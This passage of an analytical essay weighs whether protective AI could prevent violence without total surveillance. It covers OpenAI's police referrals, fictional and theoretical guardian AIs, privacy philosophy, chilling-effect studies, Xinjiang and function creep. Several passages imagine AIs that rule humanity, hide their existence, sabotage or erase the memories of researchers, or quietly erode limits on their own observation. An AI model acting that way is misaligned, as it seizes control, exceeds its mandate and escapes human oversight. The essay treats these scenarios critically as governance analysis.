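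Not all of these measures involve more surveillance. A company that refuses to reconstruct a past massacre for anyone doesn't have to judge who is asking. Ending a conversation or alerting a parent is milder than calling the police, and it may work better for a teenager who is fantasizing. OpenAI has published no earlier total, so it is unclear whether referrals have gone up since the shooting. One company's history over about a year fits the prediction that each failure leads to closer watching and faster reporting, but it can't show that the process has no limit.

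If referrals did increase sharply, the police would have to check them. A company that refers cases it is unsure about can create the same problem of false leads that Jonas and Harper saw in searches for terrorists.

### A search without a warrant

OpenAI's automated tools search conversations before anyone suspects the user of anything, which makes the system mass surveillance in the sense Emmerson used, though a company runs it instead of a state. Employees make the decisions under criteria the company wrote and can change, and no judge or minister approves anything in advance. A federal appeals court ruled that Baltimore's surveillance flights violated the Fourth Amendment, but the amendment restricts the government and generally doesn't apply to a private company that searches its own service on its own initiative. The results can still reach the police, including those of another country,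 as in the Brazilian case.

OpenAI's defenders can reply that people choose to use ChatGPT, that the company limits reviewers' access to user data, and that police must still justify an arrest. They can also say that an employee who reads a detailed plan to kill a child can't decently ignore it. This is convincing for a detailed plan, but less so if the company's test for reporting users doesn't require one, because a looser test will lead it to report more people for how they sound. A warrant at least requires a judge, who is outside the investigation, to agree that the suspicion is strong enough.

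A person who is reported also has little chance to object. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, and its April post describes staff who check those appeals. The post describes no way to appeal a referral and doesn't say whether the company ever tells people it has reported them. The farmer in Espírito Santo got his first chance to dispute the company's reading of his messages after the police had arrested him.

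## Could a protective AI police human conflict without observing everything?

OpenAI can close an account or call the police, but it can't physically stop an attack. Since at least the 1950s, writers have imagined machines that could. These machines differ in what they forbid, how they enforce it and how much they need to see, so comparing them helps show whether preventing violence requires watching everyone.

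### Imagined guardians

In Isaac Asimov's short story "All the Troubles of the World" (1958), every adult on Earth gives detailed personal information to a computer called Multivac. It calculates how likely each person is to commit a crime, and officials intervene beforehand, which has almost eliminated murder. When it predicts a grave crime by a man named Joseph Manners, officials confine him to his house. But the danger comes from his teenage son, whom the computer counts as part of his father because minors have no file of their own. The boy asks Multivac how to help his father, and its instructions nearly lead him to destroy the computer, which later tells an official that it wants to die.

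In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) described a far more powerful guardian, the "Sysop". This superintelligent AI would run beneath everything people did with physical objects, much as an operating system runs beneath a computer's programs. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". People could ask it for almost anything that didn't violate others' rights, but it would refuse, for example, to kill someone or to upgrade a person's mind against their will.

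Yudkowsky thought that a benevolent AI would probably take on this role for two reasons. If many independent AIs each ran their own territory, one of them would eventually turn out to be an aggressor. And if every territory had perfect defenses, nobody could rescue people whose ruler tortured them.

Yudkowsky hoped the Sysop would be unobtrusive. A person who disliked interference could do anything with his own property, but would get an "illegal operation" error if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he wanted to show that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness". He also thought the programmers should not decide whether to have a Sysop. If nobody can safely hold so much power, he argued, a benevolent AI would work that out and choose a different arrangement.

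In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an AI limited to being about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. For up to 200 years, it would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to create a superintelligence they wanted. It would then hand over to a more intelligent AI. Installing the Nanny would require either one party acting without everyone else's permission or closer cooperation between the great powers than exists today. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a Nanny that blocks dramatically superhuman AI forever.

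Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, starts from Bostrom's worry that new technologies give small groups the power to do enormous damage. Some scholars want states to respond with mass surveillance. Torres objects that the same technologies weaken states' ability to enforce the law, and sees only one plausible solution, a "supersingleton", which would be a single world order run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract. The podcast episode *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence* presents the same argument, moving from mass surveillance to false positives, dystopian government and finally benevolent superintelligent rule.

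A ruler that replaced the surveillance states would still have to detect whatever they had been looking for, so replacing them would change who watches but might not reduce how much they watch. The social contract might give the ruler legitimacy at the start, but no other party would be strong enough to enforce the contract afterwards.

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) imagined several futures with superintelligent AI, including one ruled by a "benevolent dictator". Everyone in it wears a bracelet or implant that can monitor, sedate, punish or kill them. The AI bans violence, weapons and rival superintelligences everywhere. Different sectors of the Earth add their own rules, and people who dislike them can move to another sector. *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, 2017), notes that most people in this world approve of the arrangement.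 Their approval is weak evidence, though, because people who want more say keep quiet, knowing that challenging the machine would be suicidal (Tegmark, 2017).

Tegmark's "protector god" hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It intervenes in small ways that look like luck, and he suggests that in the 1930s it might have given Hitler a fatal stroke.

| Guardian | What it observes | What it may do | Who can overrule it |
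|---|---|---|---|
| Multivac | Detailed records on every adult | Predict crimes and advise officials, who intervene | Officials, in principle |
| Sysop | Whatever people try to do with matter, at least closely enough to recognize a forbidden act | Refuse to carry out the act | Nobody |
| AI Nanny | Worldwide surveillance feeds, online and physical | Act through robots, cars and buildings; block dangerous technologies | Nobody directly, but it must listen to suggestions and leave within 200 years |
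| Benevolent dictator | Everyone, in real time | Sedate, punish, banish or execute | Nobody |
| Protector god | All human activity | Nudge events without revealing itself | Nobody |

All five guardians depend on information about the whole population, but their inventors also gave them very broad jobs. A guardian with a narrower job might need less information. Two cases help to test this. The first is the assault in the kitchen, where five minutes pass between the locking of the door and the first blow. In the second, a trained biologist works alone in a rented unit. Over six months she buys equipment and genetic material and grows a dangerous virus, and then she carries a vial of it onto a train.

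### A shorter list of forbidden harms

Tegmark's "Gatekeeper" forbids only the creation of another superintelligence. It aims to interfere as little as possible, so it uses the least intrusive surveillance that works. It starts by spreading ideas that discourage such research. If it has to, it then distracts researchers and sabotages their work, perhaps even erasing their memories. It would not stop people from causing great suffering or driving themselves extinct.

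Conn's list also includes a "1984" scenario, in which a human-led Orwellian state bans certain kinds of AI research. The Gatekeeper enforces a similar ban with minimal surveillance, while the state uses a great deal. How much a guardian has to watch depends less on how many acts it forbids than on how people could prepare for them. A Gatekeeper can limit its surveillance to data centers if building a superintelligence takes a vast one, but it has to watch laptops if a laptop is enough.

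Suppose a guardian AI is meant to prevent only mass killing. As long as making a deadly virus requires unusual equipment and genetic material, the guardian can track those and ignore everything else. But it would miss someone who found a way to make the virus from ordinary groceries, the biological version of Bostrom's "easy nukes". To catch that person, it would need sensors in every kitchen. Those sensors would also show it knife attacks, but it wouldn't intervene because assault isn't on its list. A guardian that prevents only one kind of violence might therefore still have to watch everyone.

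In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2016) defend an imaginary guardian of this kind, a computer called the "God Machine" that predicts people's decisions and prevents only decisions to commit atrocious acts. They argue that people would keep extensive freedom, and that sparing the victims justifies the small loss. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their point that the law already denies people the freedom to commit serious crimes, and that the machine would just make such crimes "strictly impossible".

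That may fairly describe how much freedom of action people would lose, but the machine would have to monitor everyone's decisions, including the harmless ones. This machine is the only one of these guardians that might stop the man in the kitchen on Monday, when his plan exists only in his head. Even then, he might not go through with the attack on Thursday, so the machine would have to predict whether he would lose his nerve.

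Adding to the list can also require watching new places. Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to protect conscious programs as well as people, so it would have to stop anyone who tried to use a home computer to create an AI that can suffer. To do that, it would need to know what every computer was computing.

### Tolerating some failures

A guardian that is allowed to miss some attacks can watch less often. Suppose it checks each home on one randomly chosen evening in ten. It would witness about a tenth of one-off attacks and prevent fewer still. It would do better against repeat abusers. If a man attacks his partner on 20 evenings a year, the guardian has an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one attack within the year, though often only after missing many others.

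Random checks reduce the hours of observation, but they still require a sensor in every home. The guardian could avoid that by accepting that it will fail to prevent violence in certain places. For instance, it could enter homes only when it had a specific suspicion, but it would then miss the man in the kitchen, since nobody suspected him.

Failures are much harder to accept in the biologist's case, and the risk depends heavily on how many people try. Suppose inspectors visit every private laboratory at a random time each month, and each visit independently has an even chance of exposing the virus. Over six months they would miss one project in 64. If ten people in the world attempted this, the chance that none succeeded would be about 85 percent. If 8,000 did, about 125 would succeed. The guardian would also need a way to find unregistered laboratories, such as the rented unit, before inspectors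 could visit them.

Tegmark's protector god also allows some preventable suffering, but for a different reason. It holds back so that people won't notice it, which he compares to the British codebreakers of the Second World War. They knew of some German submarine attacks in advance and let many go ahead, because stopping them all would have revealed that they could read the messages. This kind of tolerance doesn't reduce surveillance, because the AI still monitors everyone closely and then decides when to act. Accepting more failures reduces surveillance only if the AI is allowed to leave some activity unmonitored.

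### Waiting for a call

A guardian that acts only when a victim calls doesn't need to know anything about people who don't call. Suppose a man has locked the door and moved a woman's phone to another room. She would need a device that responds to a spoken phrase. A small program on the device could listen for that phrase and discard all other sound without transmitting it. If she noticed the locked door and the missing phone, she might have almost five minutes to use the device. Once she said the phrase, the guardian would learn her address, start listening, and perhaps unlock the door or send someone from nearby.

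A victim might not suspect anything until she sees the knife. Other victims are asleep, very young, or afraid of what will happen after help leaves. Many victims never tell the police, and an easier way to call would probably help some of them, but it wouldn't remove the fear. An attacker could also call first and accuse the victim. Once called, the guardian has to look around the room and quickly judge who needs protection.

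This mandate does almost nothing to stop the biologist, because a call can prevent harm only if somebody recognizes the danger in time. She works alone, so no colleague can report her, and the passengers on the train don't know they are victims until they fall ill.

### A guardian for each person

Suppose instead that everyone has a personal AI that protects only its owner and reports nothing to anyone else. The woman's AI would hear the door lock and see the knife. It could warn her, or move a household robot between her and the man. It would need no file on him and no central database.

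An AI guardian that protects one person would still observe anyone else in the room with her. If everybody had such a guardian, sensors would cover every shared room. Machines would then be monitoring everyone's actions at home, which would amount to total observation even though no government could search the recordings. This arrangement avoids total observation only if guardians are optional and enough people do without them.

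Secrecy between guardians also makes them less effective. If the man attacked a previous partner, her guardian can't warn anyone. Nobody arrests him after a failed attack, so he can try again. If the woman can switch off her guardian, he can force her to, and if she can't, she has to live with it even when she doesn't want it. The man would have a guardian as well, and the two systems might reach different conclusions about who was attacking whom.

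The biologist's guardian would protect her from accidents with the virus and tell nobody. The other passengers' guardians would first encounter the virus on the train and would also fail unless they could detect it in the air.

Yudkowsky also considered a world without a Sysop, in which benevolent AIs work alongside people and refuse to take part in harm. An AI employed in nanotechnology would develop defenses but refuse to design weapons. A laboratory assistant of this kind would need to know only what a biologist asked it to do. Its refusal would stop her if she couldn't do the work without an AI's help and no other AI would provide it.

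### Making the act impossible

To block the laser, the Sysop has to know that the object is a laser, where it is pointing and whose house is there, even though the Sysop's error message suggests that the environment itself could prevent violence without anyone watching. The same beam pointed at a block of steel would be harmless. Enforcing any rule that depends on context in this way requires checking every action and knowing its context.

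Some safeguards need very little observation. Certain table saws stop the blade within milliseconds of touching skin, regardless of who is using them or why. A knife that worked the same way would need no sensors in the room. But an attacker in a kitchen also has his fists, a heavy pan and perhaps a staircase. To make all of these harmless, the guardian would have to control his body, which requires total observation from the inside. Tegmark describes such a system, Vertebrane, from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*. It connects to people's brains, monitors everything they sense and can switch off their movements if they seem about to commit a crime.

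Physical barriers suit the biologist's case much better. Her virus has to travel from the vial through the air and into other people's cells. Good air filters or a suitable vaccine would block it without anyone knowing who released it, just as they would block a virus from a passenger who happened to be ill. They would fail against a pathogen that the vaccine didn't match, or in a place without filters, but these gaps don't depend on how closely anyone watched the biologist. Barriers work here because few people need the virus's route between people for anything else, whereas an assault uses the same hands and kitchen tools that people need to cook dinner.

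### What a capable system can infer

The narrower mandates depend on a guardian not knowing what happens in a home where it has no sensor. A very capable system might work it out from other data. Federal agencies already use bulk data to link anonymous accounts to real names, and OpenAI estimates from people's behavior whether they are under 18. A far more capable AI might infer from purchases, travel, electricity use and other people's posts who lives with whom, who is ill and who is afraid of a partner. If so, the guardian could keep to a policy of not looking inside homes and still know what happens there.

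Making everyone's data equally available would not solve this. *The Transparent Society*, an essay based on David Brin's 1998 book of the same name, argues that surveillance would be safer if everybody could watch everybody, including the police and politicians. Its author hopes the public would then have as much surveillance capacity as Google, but concedes that large companies may still be better at analyzing the data. A commenter adds that equal access to raw information doesn't bring an equal ability to process it. A superintelligence would have the greatest advantage in processing it, and every new public record would increase that advantage.

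The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, shows that analyzing data cannot produce more information about an event than the data already contain. The man in the kitchen told nobody about his decision on Monday and bought nothing. If the decision left no outward trace, no system could detect it, however intelligent.

Weak traces have limited value too. Suppose a serious attack will happen this month in one household in 1,000, and some pattern in public data is 20 times as common in those households as in others. If the guardian suspected every household with the pattern, it would be wrong about 49 times out of 50. Lasting facts, such as an illness or a relationship, leave many traces over the years, but a sudden decision leaves few or none. Inference may therefore expose much of people's private lives and still prevent few sudden attacks.

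The biologist is easier to find by inference because she spends six months buying things and visiting the unit. A guardian that combined records of her purchases, electricity use and training might identify her without seeing inside the unit. For crimes that take long preparation, inference could partly replace sensors, but only if the guardian could search similar records on everyone else.

If the AI declines to look only as a matter of policy, people may not be able to rely on it. Goertzel argues that an AI has no reason to become greedy or drop its goals, because power's tendency to corrupt comes from human psychology. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument. But an AI could keep its goals and still misread them. Goertzel admits that this problem has no perfect solution, and that the Nanny might even misinterpret its instruction to stay open to correction. According to the wiki entry *Nanny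 AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a fully benevolent AI. If so, there would be much less reason to build a Nanny first.

Goertzel's main safeguard also depends on inference. The Nanny would avoid any action that a strong majority would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". People wouldn't know in advance, so the Nanny would have to predict what they would think. Whether it may look into homes would then depend on its own model of public opinion, which outsiders couldn't easily check. People couldn't even ask whether the protector god may look into their homes, because they wouldn't know it was there.

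The recent essay *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that an AI would at first leave people free to decide in the areas that matter less to it, and later narrow that freedom. A policy limiting what the AI observes could erode in the same way, one reasonable exception at a time. Courts or auditors could catch this only if they understood what the system was inferring, which would get harder as the AI became more capable.

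This objection is most serious for a single, very intelligent guardian with an open-ended mandate. If it is told to prevent harm, failing to draw any useful inference counts as a failure, so the mandate conflicts with the policy. A device that listens for one phrase has no such instruction, and it doesn't need to be intelligent or connected to other data. An engineer can open it and check what it transmits. An air filter protects people without inferring anything. Some other powerful AI might still draw conclusions about people from public data, but it could do that whether or not its job was to protect them. Cryptographic methods could also limit what a system receives.

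### Which mandates require total observation?

| Mandate | Observation it needs | Assault in the kitchen | Virus in the rented unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent nearly all harm | Everyone, everywhere | Stops it only if help is within seconds | Likely to stop it |
| Prevent only mass killing | Dangerous materials, or everyone if ordinary ones are enough | Ignores it | Stops it if she needs unusual materials |
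| Accept some failures | Random checks or selected places | Usually misses it, but finds many repeat abusers | Depends on how many people try |
| Act only on a call | Almost nothing until someone calls | Helps if she can call in time | Misses it |
| Protect one person | That person's surroundings | Could stop it | Misses it |
| Make the act impossible | None for simple barriers, everything for control of bodies | Barriers stop only some methods | Barriers could contain it |

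A society could divide the job of protection among several measures instead of giving it all to one guardian. It could use filters and vaccines against pathogens, monitor dangerous materials, and offer anyone who wants one a home device that answers calls for help. Together these would need far less observation than Multivac or the benevolent dictator, and none of them requires a superintelligence.

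Protections that don't observe everything would still fail to protect a woman who doesn't see the knife coming, and they would fail against a weapon that anyone could make from household goods and no barrier could stop. Preventing nearly every attack of either kind does require total observation, or something equivalent such as control over people's bodies. Stopping the knife attack also requires something in the room that can act within seconds.

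## What does total observation cost the people observed?

Even if, as Bostrom estimates, one person in a million would cause mass destruction, most people will never seriously assault anyone. Total observation would monitor them anyway, so they would bear most of its burden.

The mildest form of total observation would be a machine that watches every room and understands what happens there, but never shares what it sees, and no human could look inside it. It couldn't call the police, since that would reveal something, so it would have to stop attacks itself by unlocking a door or sending a robot. If even this machine harms the people it watches, systems that share what they see probably harm them more.

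### Does a machine invade anyone's privacy?

In December 2005, days after the press revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had been intercepting Americans' communications without warrants, the federal judge Richard Posner defended such programs in the Washington Post. He wrote that machine collection and processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not sentient and its sifting keeps most private data away from human intelligence officers. The legal blog TeachPrivacy called the argument startling, because Posner wanted to collect data on people whether or not anyone suspected them. Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself*, accepted that computers aren't sentient but objected that Posner treated the spread of spying from foreigners to citizens as proof of a gap in the country's defenses, when it could equally show that agencies watch whomever they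 can.

In *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, Posner later separated two reasons for wanting to conceal something. He imagines that a stranger in a remote country sees secretly taken nude photographs of a woman and then destroys them. She suffers no practical harm, but she may be distressed to learn of it, and Posner counts the distress as real even if it is irrational. If the stranger instead blackmails her with them, she has a different and stronger complaint.

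The sealed guardian can't blackmail anyone, so only the first kind of harm remains, and its size depends on how much people mind a machine seeing them. Many people undress in front of a phone without worrying about it, but they might feel differently about a machine that talks. Calo asks whether machines that seem human raise their own privacy questions, and begins with Ms. Dewey, a search engine that Microsoft ran as a marketing campaign. A filmed actress reacted to what people typed and tapped on the screen if they took too long. A guardian that spoke to people in their kitchens, as Bostrom's freedom tags do, would be more like Ms. Dewey than like a spam filter.

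Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, goes further than Posner. He imagines a democratic state that collects enormous amounts of data, with safeguards so good that nobody ever looks at the data illicitly and no future government misuses it. He thinks objecting to such "perfectly benign surveillance" would be irrational because it adds security and has no obvious downside. He admits that the thought still makes him uneasy, but attributes this to people having learned their reactions from real surveillance systems, none of which is perfectly benign.

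That is a plausible account of the unease. The example shows that collecting data isn't bad in itself, but because it assumes there is no risk, it can't settle most of the disagreement, which is about how much risk a real system would carry.

### Access or control

Philosophers disagree about whether people lose privacy only when others learn something about them, or as soon as they lose control over whether others can. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, defends the first view, the access account. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on the table of a stranger, who truthfully tells him she never opened it. Macnish argues that he lost control of the diary but not any privacy. On this view, a government that collects people's emails but never reads them doesn't violate their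 privacy.

Macnish still thinks the government is at fault. Privacy protects other things, such as security, and people who lose control of their information are more likely to have it read. Since they can't tell whether anyone has looked, it is prudent for them to act as if someone has. He thinks this can harm them more than an actual violation of privacy would.

The sealed guardian reads everything, so on the access account, whether people lose privacy depends on whether a machine counts as a reader. Macnish argues, and Königs agrees, that there is a significant difference between a human and a system that lacks "semantic understanding". That distinction was easy to apply to the keyword searches of 2013. But a guardian that can tell a quarrel from the beginning of an attack must grasp what people mean, at least well enough to act on it. If understanding requires consciousness, nobody knows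 whether such a machine would understand anything. The exemption for machines is therefore least secure for the kind of machine that could prevent violence.

On the control account, everyone under the sealed guardian has lost a great deal. Julie Inness, one of its main defenders, gives the example of a woman who hides under her bed to avoid a peeping Tom. He sees nothing of her, but Inness thinks he has violated her privacy because she has to hide in a place that should be hers to control. Macnish replies that the man intrudes on a private space but only threatens to learn something about her. Either way, she could hide from him, which nobody could do under total observation.

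On a newer version of the control account, privacy depends on where a flow of information starts. Asgarinia (2023), in *Convergence of the source control and actual access accounts of privacy*, illustrates this with another diary. A stranger in a coffee shop is determined to read the last entry before three o'clock, and she is too strong for the owner to stop. At five to three the owner, unaware of this, comes back and asks her to read it. She reads it because he wanted her to, so on this view he keeps his privacy. People who sincerely asked a guardian to watch them would also keep theirs, even if it would have watched them anyway, but most people under total observation would not have asked.

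Agreeing to be observed for one purpose doesn't mean agreeing to everything a watcher can infer. Asgarinia describes Annabel, who gives her DNA to researchers studying a common disease. One of them infers from it that she has a rare disorder, which she wanted to keep to herself. Asgarinia argues that Annabel has lost privacy even though she gave the sample willingly. Similarly, a woman might agree to sensors that listen for violence and lose privacy when the guardian infers from them that she is pregnant.

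Chopra and White argue in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?* that what matters is what a machine is able and empowered to do with information, not whether the machine is its only reader. They add that the law may treat information held by a company's software as known to the company. By this test, a sealed guardian with no means of acting is close to harmless, but one that can lock doors and send robots is not, even if it shares nothing it observes. Its secrecy is also imperfect, because neighbors learn something when a robot arrives at a house on a quiet street.

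### At the watcher's mercy

In the republican tradition of political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome, freedom means not being subject to someone else's unchecked power. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes slavery as the extreme case. A slave was unfree however much latitude the master allowed, because that latitude depended on the master's wishes. Any degree of such domination reduces a person's freedom. But people can interfere with someone without dominating him, as when a smoker's friends take away any cigarette they see him light because he asked them to.

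Roberts (2015) argues in *A republican account of the value of privacy* that when surveillance takes away a person's privacy, it can give others power over her. On his view, this reduces her freedom even if nobody uses the power and she never finds out. Her loss is harder to explain on a liberal account, which treats freedom as the absence of interference and may value privacy because being watched changes how people act. Nobody has interfered with her, and she hasn't changed how she acts.

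The sealed guardian does worst on this test because it must be able to stop people to protect them, and it can stop a man from leaving his house as easily as from picking up a knife. A machine that only recorded would have no power over anyone, although whoever could unseal it would. Even if the guardian behaves well, it is still their master. To fix this, the people it watches would have to control it, as the smoker controls his friends. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, argues that people are free only if they can hold algorithms and their developers accountable. But courts can't review a decision to restrain someone unless they can see the observations behind it. Sealing the guardian protects people from prying officials but also stops anyone from checking whether it treats them fairly, and opening it to inspectors restores human access to what it observes.

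One objection is that the republican view condemns too much, since any competent police force could do terrible things if it chose to. Republicans answer that law and elections constrain a police force, and that such constraint is a matter of degree. The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a deeper challenge, arguing that people's real objection is to standing below other people in a hierarchy. If so, being subject to a machine that serves nobody's interests may be less bad than being subject to an official. But a machine with an owner, or with engineers who can rewrite it, would still put some people above others.

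### How people behave when they think someone is watching

Bostrom concedes that people who believe everything is on the record might become more guarded and "blandly conventional", and that unpopular minorities could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous. Researchers have tested some of these claims.

In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism. The 32 months he studied spanned June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the NSA collected. After the disclosures, views fell by nearly 30 percent and the trend changed from rising to falling. His comparison with articles on other subjects makes a general decline in Wikipedia reading an unlikely explanation.

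The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 complicates the timing, because it would have sent people to some of these articles shortly before the disclosures. The long-term change in trend is harder to explain that way. If Penney is right, people avoided reading an encyclopedia, even though doing so was legal and hardly any of them had reason to think it would get them arrested. They were also reacting largely to collection by machines. But they may have been afraid that a person would eventually read the records, so the study can't show how they would react to a guardian that never shared anything, and such a guardian would spare them that fear only if they believed it kept the records private.

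Some reactions to being watched may not depend on what people fear. In *Big Brother*, Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert (2024) tested how quickly 54 people noticed faces made hard to see. Those who knew cameras were filming them noticed the faces almost a second sooner than the others, although the task had nothing to do with privacy. Being watched seems to make people involuntarily more alert to others. The experiment was small and short, and it doesn't show whether people get used to cameras after a year.

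The best evidence on long exposure comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, relied on informers among ordinary citizens. Königs cites an estimate that roughly one East German in thirty informed for the regime. Some Stasi district offices recruited more heavily than others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares otherwise similar neighboring counties on either side of a district border and follows their residents after reunification. Long after the Stasi had gone, people in counties that had had more informers trusted strangers and institutions less, earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves.

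East Germans who were afraid to speak had to wonder which friend or colleague would report them, and after 1990 many people read their files and found out. Automated observation wouldn't depend on friends and colleagues as informers, so it might do less damage to trust. Bostrom suggests that effective policing could create trust, since people would have less to fear from each other. The economic damage could also have come from the Stasi's power to wreck careers, and whoever controlled an automated system would have the same power.

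Recent evidence on attitudes suggests resignation as much as fear. For *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026), Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues assembled 48 people who live near a fiber-optic cable between Southampton and London. A new technique can turn such cables into sensors that pick up vibrations from traffic, leaking pipes or footsteps. Over 11 hours of workshops, participants worried about pervasive monitoring, hacking and misuse by the state, and felt they had little say in the matter. Yet they often ranked surveillance low when asked what the researchers should study. Dalgleish and colleagues suggest fatigue as one reason. Another is that some participants may have taken a vote for the topic as a vote for more surveillance. The panel was small and underrepresented lower social grades, and what people say in a workshop is weaker evidence than what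 they read or whom they trust.

*How to Preserve Privacy in the Age of Mass Surveillance*, by the philosopher Patrick Anderson on the Blog of the APA, lists four purposes that the sociologist Alan Westin gave for privacy in 1967. Privacy gives people an inner space free from manipulation, a rest from the pressure to conform, a chance to examine their own conduct, and a way to choose whom to confide in. A sealed guardian would leave the last of these mostly intact, since no other person would learn anything. It is less clear that people would still get a rest from pressure. A man who shouts at an empty room to calm down may stop if he thinks the guardian could mistake it for a threat, and he would learn to stop even faster if there were false alarms.

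### Xinjiang

The people of Xinjiang, in China, have been watched more intrusively than any other large population in recent years. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits to pick out people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' app with the help of a security company, and its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), describes 36 types of people whom the app marked for attention. The conduct the app flagged was nearly all lawful. It included rarely socializing with neighbors, often avoiding the front door, using an unusual amount of electricity and collecting money for mosques with enthusiasm. The app also treated 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and software that hides a user's location.

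The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, according to a government bulletin that reached the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and detained another 706 as criminals, so about two in three lost their freedom. Bostrom imagined that a public frightened by the destruction of a city might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter, but the detentions in Xinjiang followed no such catastrophe.

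Human Rights Watch (2023) also studied phone searches in the regional capital, Urumqi. Over nine months the police searched 1.2 million phones for files on a master list of about 50,000, and found matches on some 1,400 phones. That is about one phone in 850, close to the false-positive rate of 0.1 percent assumed earlier for a worldwide search. The software found what the police were looking for, so these matches were not false positives in the usual sense. But more than half of the matched files were common religious material, and only about 9 percent had violent content, because the police had defined ordinary Islam as a sign of violence.

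The Chinese government describes the system as counterterrorism, and there had been real attacks, including a 2014 market bombing in Urumqi that killed dozens of people. The government says the region has had no attacks for years. Even if that is true and the surveillance is the reason, hundreds of thousands of people lost their freedom in the process. Better technology would not have helped them, because a more accurate system would have found more people who prayed.

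### Uses nobody agreed to

Defenders of total observation in democracies can reply that Xinjiang shows what a dictatorship does with surveillance. Königs accepts that there is a moral difference between the NSA and the Stasi, but he gives three reasons to worry about surveillance even in established democracies. They may decay, so that later governments inherit the system. Their laws may impose disproportionate punishments. And their procedures don't meet the standards of the main theories of democratic legitimacy, which casts doubt on the authority of some of their laws.

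The worry about punishment gets worse as enforcement improves. Legislators often set heavy penalties for acts that the police rarely detect, and if the police detected all of them, courts would impose those penalties on far more people than anyone had planned for. Some laws survive only because nobody enforces them. Until 2022, sex between men was a crime in Singapore, even in private, punishable by up to two years in prison, but the government had said that it would not actively enforce the law. Under total observation, the authorities would have had a recording of every offense, and only that promise would have protected the men from prosecution. A guardian that prevented every illegal act would also have stopped gay men in many countries from living openly in violation of the law, which helped them change other people's minds and win reform.

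Function creep, the use of a surveillance system beyond the purpose that justified it, has happened in democracies too. Königs mentions the FBI's surveillance of domestic political groups, which included wiretapping Martin Luther King. In Britain, construction companies kept a secret blacklist of more than 3,000 workers they regarded as troublemakers and used it to refuse them jobs.

Surveillance can spread beyond its original purpose even when officials have good intentions. In 2020 the Singapore government introduced an app to trace contacts of people with Covid-19, and promised to use the data only for that. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime. Solving a murder is a good use of data, and this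 kind of expansion is hard to resist because each new purpose can be defended and few officials want to explain to a victim's family why they left evidence unused. If a system recorded every room, officials would face such requests whenever a serious crime went unsolved. If an AI can detect assault, someone will ask why it isn't also used to detect child neglect, then drug dealing, then tax fraud.

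In 2026 the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over who should set such limits. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. In a public statement on February 26, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the company's exclusions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was illegal, and objected to a supplier dictating how the military could use what it bought. It then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

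Both sides had a point. It is odd to rely on a contractor for a constitutional safeguard, because a contractor answers to no voters and can change its mind. But if Amodei is right about bought data, "any lawful purpose" could include something close to the surveillance that the department called illegal. Protective AI would raise the same problem, since lawmakers can expand what is lawful after the system is running.

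### Could observation make a tyranny permanent?

Bostrom acknowledges that better social control could help despotic regimes protect themselves from rebellion. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found signs that it already does. The study combined records of Chinese government purchases of facial recognition with data on more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more of the technology after local unrest. People protest more in fine weather, and the study used this to test whether the technology worked. Fine weather increased unrest less in places that had bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software for both the state and commercial customers.

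The study covers one country over a few years, and places that buy cameras may hire more police at the same time. It also measures protests, which are very different from revolutions. Still, its method addresses the most obvious objection, that governments buy cameras where unrest is already likely.

In the long term, total observation could make revolt impossible. Rebels have to find each other, agree on a plan and act together, which takes much longer than a sudden attack by one person. A resistance movement is easier to detect than a lone attacker for the same reasons that a group plot is. A guardian that can reliably stop five people from building a germ weapon can also stop five people from planning a strike.

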